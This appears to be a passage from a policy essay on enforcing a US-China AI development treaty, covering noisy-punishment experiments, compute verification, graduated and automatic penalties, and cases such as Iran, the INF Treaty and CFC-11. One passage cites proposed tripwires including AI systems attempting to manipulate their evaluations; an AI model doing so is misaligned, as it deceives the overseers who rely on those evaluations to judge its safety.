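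In the last five periods, groups that could punish achieved 69 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation when their signals were accurate, 44 per cent when one signal in ten was wrong, and 8 per cent when half were wrong. Groups that could not punish achieved 34 to 37 per cent. The ability to punish therefore did not clearly help when one signal in ten was wrong, and it greatly reduced the gains when half were.

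Mistaken punishment did lasting damage. Each point of punishment raised the next contribution by about 0.7 for people who had given less than average, but lowered it by about 0.5 for people who had given the average or more. Grechenig and colleagues conclude that rules should restrict punishment by requiring high standards of proof when information is poor. They note that in the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice put the burden of proof on the state that claimed self-defence. The draft AI treaty instead puts the burden of proof about intent on the accused state once it has exceeded the training limits.

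People may judge a dispute more carefully when they have no stake in it. In Baumann and Friehe's experiment in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, outside punishers responded to the quality of the evidence, but not to the amount of harm or the size of the sanction. Potential violators responded strongly to the probability of punishment, but not to its severity. This suggests that a very large penalty F may not make up for a low probability of punishment p.

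Cooperation can also depend on who decides the punishment. *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015) found that groups cooperated and earned more when they decided on punishment by majority vote than when members punished individually, even with imperfect information. Voting mainly protected contributors from being punished. Giving one person the sole power to punish is less promising, since *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer et al., 2016) found that this stopped the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation. An AI coalition with many members could vote, but in an agreement between the United States and China, a majority would require both to agree.

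### Forgiving the first breach

In these experiments, the mistakes were in what people saw. A laboratory that miscounts its operations makes a different kind of mistake, because it exceeds the limit without meaning to. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), studied this kind with 384 subjects at Harvard who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. In some sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight or one in sixteen. Players saw what their partner had done, but not whether it was intentional.

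Errors made people more patient. In the version where cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 8, subjects overlooked a partner's first defection 42 per cent of the time when there were no errors, 77 per cent when one move in sixteen went wrong, and 66 per cent when one in eight did. Cooperation was about as common with the lower error rate as with none (82 and 78 per cent), but fell to 59 per cent with the higher rate. Lenient strategies earned the most where lasting cooperation was possible, but people who always defected did best where cooperating gave the partner only 1.5 times its cost. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that a later team successfully replicated the study.

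Partners can also exploit leniency. One popular strategy was to retaliate only after two defections in a row, and Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that a partner could take advantage of it by defecting every other round.

A treaty would have the same problem. Suppose the parties keep the sensitive trigger from the first table but review the evidence every two periods, and punish only if both periods produced an alarm. Their chance of punishing a complying state falls to 0.09 per review. A state that breaks the agreement in both periods gains 20 and faces a 0.64 chance of punishment, so a penalty of 36 deters it. But a state that breaks it in only one period gains 10 and raises its chance of punishment only from 0.09 to 0.24, so deterring it takes a penalty of 67. With that penalty, a complying state would lose 3 a period to false alarms instead of 6, but the parties would have to be willing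 to impose a penalty more than three times as large as before.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to governments. Most subjects in Bonn and all in Sydney were students, and subjects earned an average of about €14 in Bonn and A$29 in Sydney. They could not question one another, demand an inspection or hire experts, and the games were designed to make it hard to recognise a persistent offender. Governments can do all these things, which might help them handle errors better, but they also face rivals, domestic critics and the possibility of war, which might have the opposite effect.

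Treaty designers should therefore not rely on the numbers, and an error rate of 10 per cent in a game has no obvious equivalent in arms control. The basic mechanism is more likely to apply to treaties, because a state has less reason to comply if complying doesn't protect it from punishment, whatever the stakes. The results on leniency apply less well, because no single move in these games could end the competition. A state could safely forgive one training run that exceeds the limit, but perhaps not one that produces a superintelligence.

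### Significant violations

Cold War negotiators did not expect to catch every violation. When the US Senate considered the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1988, Paul Nitze, a senior American arms-control adviser, said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. By that standard, the treaty could still succeed if the United States missed a few missiles that made no military difference.

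This standard makes weak detection acceptable when a breach takes a long time to become dangerous. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a hidden project, they have a 92 per cent chance of finding it within two years, but only 47 per cent within six months. To reach 90 per cent within six months, they would need a monthly chance of 32 per cent, which would probably mean accepting more false alarms.

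It is hard to decide which breaches are significant. Cold War negotiators could count missiles and estimate the effect of ten more. Scher and colleagues set a low training limit because nobody has a comparable way to estimate what another 10^24 operations would do.

Even with a familiar weapon, how much uncertainty to accept was a political choice. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. On-site inspections could settle doubtful cases, but they also gave inspectors opportunities to spy. In early 1963, according to an article in War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

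Suppose a country had 50 suspicious tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose at random which ones to investigate. Increasing the number of inspections from three to seven would nearly double the chance of catching at least one test, from 28 to 55 per cent. It would also more than double the number of foreign visits to sensitive places, and inspectors would still have a 45 per cent chance of missing every test.

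### Which signs of a breach are ambiguous

AI chips present a similar problem because the same chips can serve permitted and forbidden purposes. War on the Rocks compares them with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes as well as research. To show that none of this is a forbidden training run, the cluster's owner may have to reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, or which sites do secret work. Better analysis of monitoring data makes breaches easier to detect but also reveals more of these secrets, so states may allow less monitoring.

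Electricity use is a weak signal even at sites inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power consumption if a government were trying to disguise the work. Temporary access to the code would help inspectors learn what power use to expect from each kind of work on that equipment. A violator could also divide a training run among several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, none large enough to look suspicious on its own.

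Records of how owners use their chips give better evidence, but a low ceiling leaves little room for error. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the owner cannot account for 2 per cent of that time, a run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP could fit in the gap. The records would have to cover more than 99 per cent of the chips' working time to enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and about 92 per cent to enforce one of 10^25. Breakdowns, abandoned experiments and careless record-keeping could easily leave a gap of a few per cent, so the lower ceiling would produce many more false alarms.

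Wasil and colleagues compare their ten methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. But combining methods can also increase false alarms. If each method has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and any one alarm can trigger a response, the chance of a false response is 40 per cent. If a response requires alarms from at least two methods, that chance falls to about 9 per cent. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they may not be, since a building that merely looks like a data centre could cause false alarms in both satellite and electricity monitoring.

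Some hardware designs would make the evidence less ambiguous. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still send text to users, but could not exchange enough data to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would then check the cables instead of interpreting what the chips were doing.

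Some small breaches are clear. Nuclear inspectors could measure Iran's small excesses over the limits in its 2015 agreement. Removing a seal, switching off a camera or turning inspectors away is also visible to others, and usually deliberate. Such acts may bring a state no direct gain, but they are better triggers for a strong response than an unexplained rise in electricity use.

Secret research, at the other extreme, leaves little physical evidence. A state that uses it to find a better algorithm may produce a surprisingly capable model without exceeding its training limit, and others might mistake that model for proof of a hidden training run.

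### Graduated responses

Starting with a mild response is one way to act on weak evidence without doing much harm to innocent states. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems successfully for generations. These communities typically gave a first offender a small penalty and raised it for serious or repeated offences. The small penalty shows offenders that others have noticed and reassures everyone else that the rules still apply. Somebody who made an honest mistake loses little and has no reason to leave the arrangement.

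This seems to contradict the theory that favours all-or-nothing punishment. Grechenig and colleagues also argue that intermediate sanctions are likely to be a poor compromise, and that it is better to punish fully when the evidence is good enough and otherwise not at all. But a mild first response can improve the evidence. If a sensitive alarm leads only to an inspection, the parties can reserve the penalty for breaches that the inspection confirms.

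Suppose the inspected state loses 1 from each inspection, and that inspections confirm a real breach nine times in ten but also report a breach one time in twenty when there was none. With the sensitive trigger, the chance of punishing a violator is 0.72 and the chance of punishing a complying state is 0.015. The penalty needed to deter a breach worth 10 is then 13.5, and a complying state expects to lose 0.5 a period, including its losses from inspections. Both figures are lower than under the cautious trigger, where the penalty was 18 and the expected loss was 0.9.

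The advantage shrinks if violators can hide the evidence before inspectors arrive. If the inspection confirms only half of real breaches, the penalty has to rise to about 25, though honest parties still lose only 0.7. The draft treaty's inspection procedure takes about six days, plus the time the Council needs to deliberate. That is short compared with a breakout time of 26 weeks, but too slow for a breach that could succeed within days.

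If the first steps of a graduated penalty are too mild, a state may accept them and keep committing small breaches. The penalty therefore has to rise quickly with repetition, and earlier offences must continue to count. But going straight to the maximum would also be a mistake, because a state that already faced the full penalty for a small breach would have no reason to avoid a larger one. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this problem as one of marginal deterrence.

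A treaty with a sensitive trigger for inspections must also allow enough inspections to investigate the alarms. If a country had 100 monitored sites, each with a 30 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, inspectors would have about 30 false alarms to investigate. The draft treaty allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. Unless the parties could resolve many of the alarms without a visit, they would have to accept less certainty or negotiate a higher limit, much the same choice that negotiators faced in 1963.

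## Whether states would carry out the penalties

Even when an inspection confirms a breach, the other parties may decide not to punish it. In *After Detection*, Iklé (1961) considered how a violator might discourage the other parties from responding, evade their response or absorb its effects.

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's reasons for pessimism. The injured country may have long-term policies that matter more to it than responding to a past breach. World opinion does little because memories are short. Sanctions have more effect on cautious governments than on adventurous ones.

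If the injured country's military response only restores the balance that would have existed without the treaty, the violator risks very little. Iklé described this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose a breach gains 10 and the others cancel that gain whenever they detect it. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, the violator still expects to gain 2. To deter it, the others must leave it worse off than before, which means spending more on defence and accepting a more dangerous rivalry. Resuming AI development after a rival's breach has the same weakness, unless the rival values the agreement itself.

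In an agreement with many members, any one breach may do little harm to most of them. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states in Iraq's. Suppose a breach does 5 units of harm to each of 20 members, and taking part in an embargo would do each of them 3 units of harm. All would gain if a joint embargo ended the harm from the breach. But if one member's participation raises the chance of success by only five percentage points, joining spares that member an expected 0.25 units of harm and does it 3. A government that prefers to stay out can dispute the evidence, which is less embarrassing than refusing to act on it.

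Roberts found few cases in which other states had brought a violator back into compliance, except after a change of regime. His two main examples of failure were North Korea and Iraq. After the 2003 invasion, however, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Inspections and sanctions had achieved more than most governments realised, and those governments kept punishing Iraq partly because it had not convinced them that it had disarmed.

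### How small breaches escape a response

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of salami slicing in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He illustrates it with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child puts its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no single step seems worth an argument. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have cut away his rivals' parties like slices of salami.

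Schelling argues that for every commitment, some breaches are too small for anyone to act on, and that it is usually unclear where that threshold lies. A state can test it with a breach it could later call an accident. If the others object, it apologises and stops, but otherwise it has a precedent for going further. Under an AI agreement, a government might carry out a training run 10 per cent above the ceiling, call the excess a counting error, and attempt a larger run if nobody complained.

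The tactic can fail, as in Schelling's example of Cuba, where the Soviet Union increased its military presence until the United States reacted in 1962. He suggests that a country unable to answer every violation could gain a reputation for occasionally overreacting. If the parties punished only one breach in five, chosen unpredictably, a penalty above 50 would deter a breach worth 10. They would face fewer but more severe crises, and a laboratory that had miscounted by accident would run the same risk as a deliberate violator.

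Enforcement also becomes more expensive once a breach is under way, because a threat alone may no longer be enough. Making a state stop something it is already doing, which Schelling calls "compellence", often requires the others to impose the penalty and keep it up until the state gives in. Suppose an embargo costs the violator 3 a month and the states imposing it 1 a month. A violator that values its project at 60 could hold out for up to 20 months, which would cost the others 20. If it expects them to give up after a year, it has good reason to hold out.

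Pressure works faster on a state that depends on the state punishing it. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and threatened to treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army, which could not do without them, and the French withdrew. Truman did not have to use force, and France had no comparable way to hurt the United States.

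### The RAND model of the race

If a state won't impose sanctions, it could answer a breach by racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the RAND model mentioned earlier, examine when this threat would be enough. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them will develop AGI first. Let:

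- W be the value of developing it first, and L the value to the other country.
- x be the chance that a country at the baseline pace wins against one that accelerates.
- c be the cost to each country of the extra danger if either accelerates.

Accelerating against a restrained rival pays if

(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c.

If W is 100, L is 20 and x is 25 per cent, the left side is 20. The countries then face a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and a trust dilemma if c is 30. Once one country accelerates, the other does better by accelerating too, because in this model its choice no longer changes the danger to either country.

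In a repeated version of the game, both countries accelerate permanently after any breach. Suppose c is 10 and that, until AGI arrives, each country earns 3 a round if both hold back, 2 if both accelerate, and 4 if it accelerates alone. A country that breaks the agreement then loses about 15 overall if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, breaks even if the chance is 50 per cent, and gains about 6 if it is 80 per cent. Retaliation therefore deters less as AGI gets closer, because the violator may win before it has suffered much.

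Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until governments have coordination mechanisms based on a common understanding of the risks. Those mechanisms must include a way to detect acceleration, or nobody will know when to retaliate. The conclusion depends on simplifying assumptions, some of which Abraham and colleagues plan to relax: the two countries are identical and judge the danger in the same way, AGI is certain to arrive, and no third country can impose a penalty. The model shows that racing is a believable response to a breach, but it does not test whether governments would choose sanctions instead.

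### What happened in four cases

Past agreements offer better evidence about what governments do after discovering a breach. These four cases range from a trivial excess to a violation that ended a treaty:

| Breach | Size | Time to respond | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's heavy water, 2016 | 0.1 tonnes above a limit of 130 | Days | Inspectors expressed concern | Iran shipped the excess abroad within weeks |
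| Iran's enrichment, from 2019 | Enrichment rose from 3.67% to 60% | Six months to a formal complaint, six years to UN sanctions | Talks, air strikes, then UN sanctions | Badly damaged sites, but inspectors lost track of the uranium |
| Russia's banned missile | Several battalions | Over three years from public accusation to sanctions, about five to the treaty's end | Talks, sanctions on two companies, withdrawal | Russia kept the missile |
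| Hidden CFC-11 production | About 13,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year | About six years to detect, roughly one more to act | Diplomatic pressure and a Chinese crackdown | Emissions fell sharply by 2019 |

The first two breaches concern the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. One limit covered heavy water, which is used in some reactors that can produce plutonium for weapons. In November 2016, inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes of it, slightly over the limit, and Iran soon sent 11 tonnes to Oman. The excess had no military importance, and Iran could correct it without losing anything it valued. Earlier that year the United States had agreed to buy 32 tonnes, which critics said rewarded Iran for producing too much. Iran probably returned to compliance more because it was easy to do so than because of any threat.

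The second case began after the United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Iran waited a year, then broke the limits in stages. In July 2019 it exceeded its permitted stock of enriched uranium and, a week later, the permitted level of enrichment. It then used more advanced centrifuges and resumed enrichment at Fordo, an underground site. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent used in weapons.

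These steps resemble Schelling's tactic, except that Iran announced them in advance and presented them as a lawful response to the American withdrawal. Iran wanted other governments to notice and offer economic relief. Britain, France and Germany made a formal complaint in January 2020 but did not restore UN sanctions, a step that would probably have ended what remained of the agreement. The United States had already imposed most of the economic penalties it could, so it had little left to threaten. Meanwhile, the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb fell from about a year to about 12 days, according to a Pentagon official's estimate in 2023.

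Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September. A second war began in February 2026. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council in October that inspectors had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. Force therefore seems to have stopped work at the sites the attackers knew about.

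It also destroyed much of the verification system. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks. In November 2026 the inspectors still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* adds that the agency does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The Iranian government refuses to readmit inspectors to the damaged sites while it faces the threat of attack, and accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes.

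Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. In November, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that economic pain had made further military action unnecessary, but the inspectors had not yet returned.

Iran is an imperfect test of enforcement, because the United States had left the agreement seven years before it attacked, and Israel had never joined. But it shows a danger for any AI agreement that relies on force. If an attack on one data centre led its owner to expel inspectors from all the others, the attackers would know less about the remaining chips, which are easier to move than a centrifuge plant.

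### The Russian missile and the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia Matters records that the State Department found Russia in violation in each of its annual compliance reports from 2014 to 2017 because of a new cruise missile that the United States called the SSC-8. Russia denied that the missile exceeded the permitted range and accused the United States of violating the treaty too.

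The Obama administration tried to resolve the dispute through talks. In December 2017 the Trump administration penalised two Russian companies and began research on an American missile of the same class. In February 2019 it announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, which ended that August. By then Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile.

The American response was close to what Iklé called restoration. It allowed the United States to build similar weapons but did not make Russia give up what it had gained. The United States also had another reason to withdraw, since China had never joined the treaty and had many missiles of this kind. The threat to leave was a weak penalty because Russia could expect the United States to want to leave anyway.

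The delay did less harm than it would under an AI agreement. A few battalions of missiles did not let Russia dominate NATO, and other American forces could still deter an attack. By the standard Paul Nitze set for the treaty, the United States had time to respond. Under an AI agreement with the same delay, a violator that needed 26 weeks to break out would finish long before the first sanctions.

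### A response that worked

CFC-11 is a chemical that damages the ozone layer. Manufacturers once used it widely to make insulating foam, but the Montreal Protocol required all countries to end almost all production by 2010. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25 per cent, after 2012. The rise was hard to explain without new, unreported production.

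Investigators from a campaign group then found Chinese foam manufacturers that admitted to using the chemical. In 2019 another scientific team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories, closed illegal production sites and strengthened monitoring. Later measurements showed that emissions had fallen sharply by 2019, both globally and in eastern China. Other countries had pressed China at treaty meetings but had not imposed trade sanctions.

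The violators appear to have been private businesses trying to save money, and the Chinese government had little to gain by protecting them. Foam makers could use legal substitutes at a modest extra cost. The evidence came from scientists outside China, so local officials could not suppress it, and continued monitoring showed whether the crackdown was working. An AI agreement might work equally well against a company that trained a forbidden model without its government's approval.

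The CFC-11 case is a poor guide to a secret government project. The Chinese government could end CFC-11 production without giving up a strategic advantage. The violation lasted about six years before scientists reported it, a delay the ozone layer could withstand because the damage accumulated slowly. A hidden training run would also leave no chemical trace for foreign scientists to measure.

These four cases cannot show how often enforcement succeeds, but they suggest that the violator's reasons matter more than the size of the first breach. National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* studies four others: the Treaty of Versailles, Iraq, North Korea and the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The United States identified the radar in 1983 as a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Six years later, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet government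 admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. By then, better relations and further arms agreements mattered more to Gorbachev than keeping it. Patience worked in this case, but few designers of an AI agreement would accept such a long delay.

### Automatic responses

Treaty designers can try to prevent delay by making penalties automatic unless someone stops them. The best-known example is the "snapback" in the Security Council resolution that endorsed the Iran agreement. Normally, any of the five permanent members can veto new sanctions. Under snapback, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a party complained of significant non-performance, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by themselves.

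The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most Council members said it had lost that right when it left the agreement. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the power was due to expire. The sanctions returned a month later, so the procedure worked as intended, but only after the three governments had spent six years deciding whether to use it.

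Snapback also restored all the UN sanctions at once, which made it unsuitable for punishing a small excess of heavy water. A government that can use a penalty only once will tend to save it for a worse breach. Russia and China rejected the legality of the restored sanctions, and the Council could not make every country carry out the legal obligation it had brought back.

The same idea could remove the veto that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China. If penalties took effect automatically unless the Executive Council agreed to stop them, neither country could block a penalty against itself. But each would still control its own customs service, chip companies and armed forces, and would have to impose the penalty on a rival that could retaliate.

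Automatic penalties can help even if they don't always work. Suppose inspectors detect 80 per cent of breaches and wrongly accuse a complying state 10 per cent of the time. If governments punish 40 per cent of the states accused, the chance of punishment is 0.32 for a state that cheats (p) and 0.04 for one that complies (f), so deterring a breach worth 10 requires a penalty of about 36. If snapback doubles the share of accusations that lead to punishment, a penalty of about 18 is enough. A complying state expects to lose about 1.4 a period in both cases, because snapback doubles the number of mistaken punishments but allows each to be half as severe. The ratio p/f also stays at 8, so snapback does not raise the greatest temptation the agreement can survive. Snapback would make matters worse if deliberation had been preventing more mistaken punishments than correct ones.

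The parties could instead agree on a series of responses in advance. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, proposes that the parties to an AI agreement define a significant breach and its consequences before one occurs. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) would require developers to slow down or pause specified work when certain warning signs appear. These could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI performs, attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations, or an unusual increase in computing power. She aims to slow development before a dangerous capability appears. She would also make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better option.

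A similar list could set out the graduated responses discussed earlier, such as suspending chip deliveries after a state is confirmed to have exceeded a limit. Negotiators can agree on these responses more easily while nobody knows which state will face them. A government that follows the list can also present its response as routine, so the accused state has less reason to fear a wider attack. But a violator can aim to stay just below the threshold for each response, and someone must still decide which threshold has been reached.

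### The United States and China in late 2026

As of November 2026, the United States and China had no agreement to limit AI development, so neither had anything to enforce. In May, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States was at least a year ahead and was "not going to be putting on brakes".

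VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for exchanges on testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This agreement would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not how powerful a system either country may build.

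The incident channel could help with enforcement later, because a quick explanation might prevent a false alarm from becoming a crisis. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. Any treaty with penalties would raise a similar question, so agreeing on this threshold would give them practice. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that the relationship allows.

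Restricting chip exports is the most obvious American penalty, but Washington has not tied those exports to Chinese restraint in AI. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and announced in December that it would permit sales of the more powerful H200. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. A restriction that applies whether or not China cooperates may slow its AI industry, but it gives China no reason to keep an agreement. To use chips as a penalty, the United States would have to offer China access to them and be willing to withdraw it after a breach.

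Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests discussing chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere for the AI talks. That might help the two governments agree on ways to report accidents. Keeping the topics separate would be harder in negotiations over a halt, because access to chips would be one of the main rewards for compliance.

China has also shown that it can harm the United States in response to American penalties. A *Financial Times* article from October 2025, published in Greek translation by Euro2day, describes three times that year when Beijing blocked punitive measures and brought Washington back to negotiations. The third time, the United States extended its semiconductor export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of Chinese companies. China responded with broad controls on rare earths, minerals that American industry needs and whose production China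 dominates. The two sides then suspended their new export restrictions for a year.

Iklé had warned that a violator might discourage the response in this way. The dispute was about trade, so it does not prove that the United States would back down over a secret AI project it saw as a threat to its survival. But if a training run were 10 per cent above a ceiling, an American president would have to weigh a small and uncertain danger against factories closing for lack of materials. Chinese leaders would face a similar choice if they caught an American company exceeding the ceiling, since penalties would put their own exports and access to technology at risk.

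Lawyers could make a response easier to justify. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Treaty law lets a party suspend an agreement after a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. An AI treaty could state that its training ceiling is essential, so that a violator could not dismiss a small excess as a technicality. International law also allows an injured state to withhold other obligations temporarily, if its response is proportionate and does not involve force. Under these rules, the United States could suspend promised chip deliveries, or China could suspend promised mineral exports, without itself becoming a violator. Each government would still have to decide whether the breach was serious enough to outweigh the drawbacks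 of responding.
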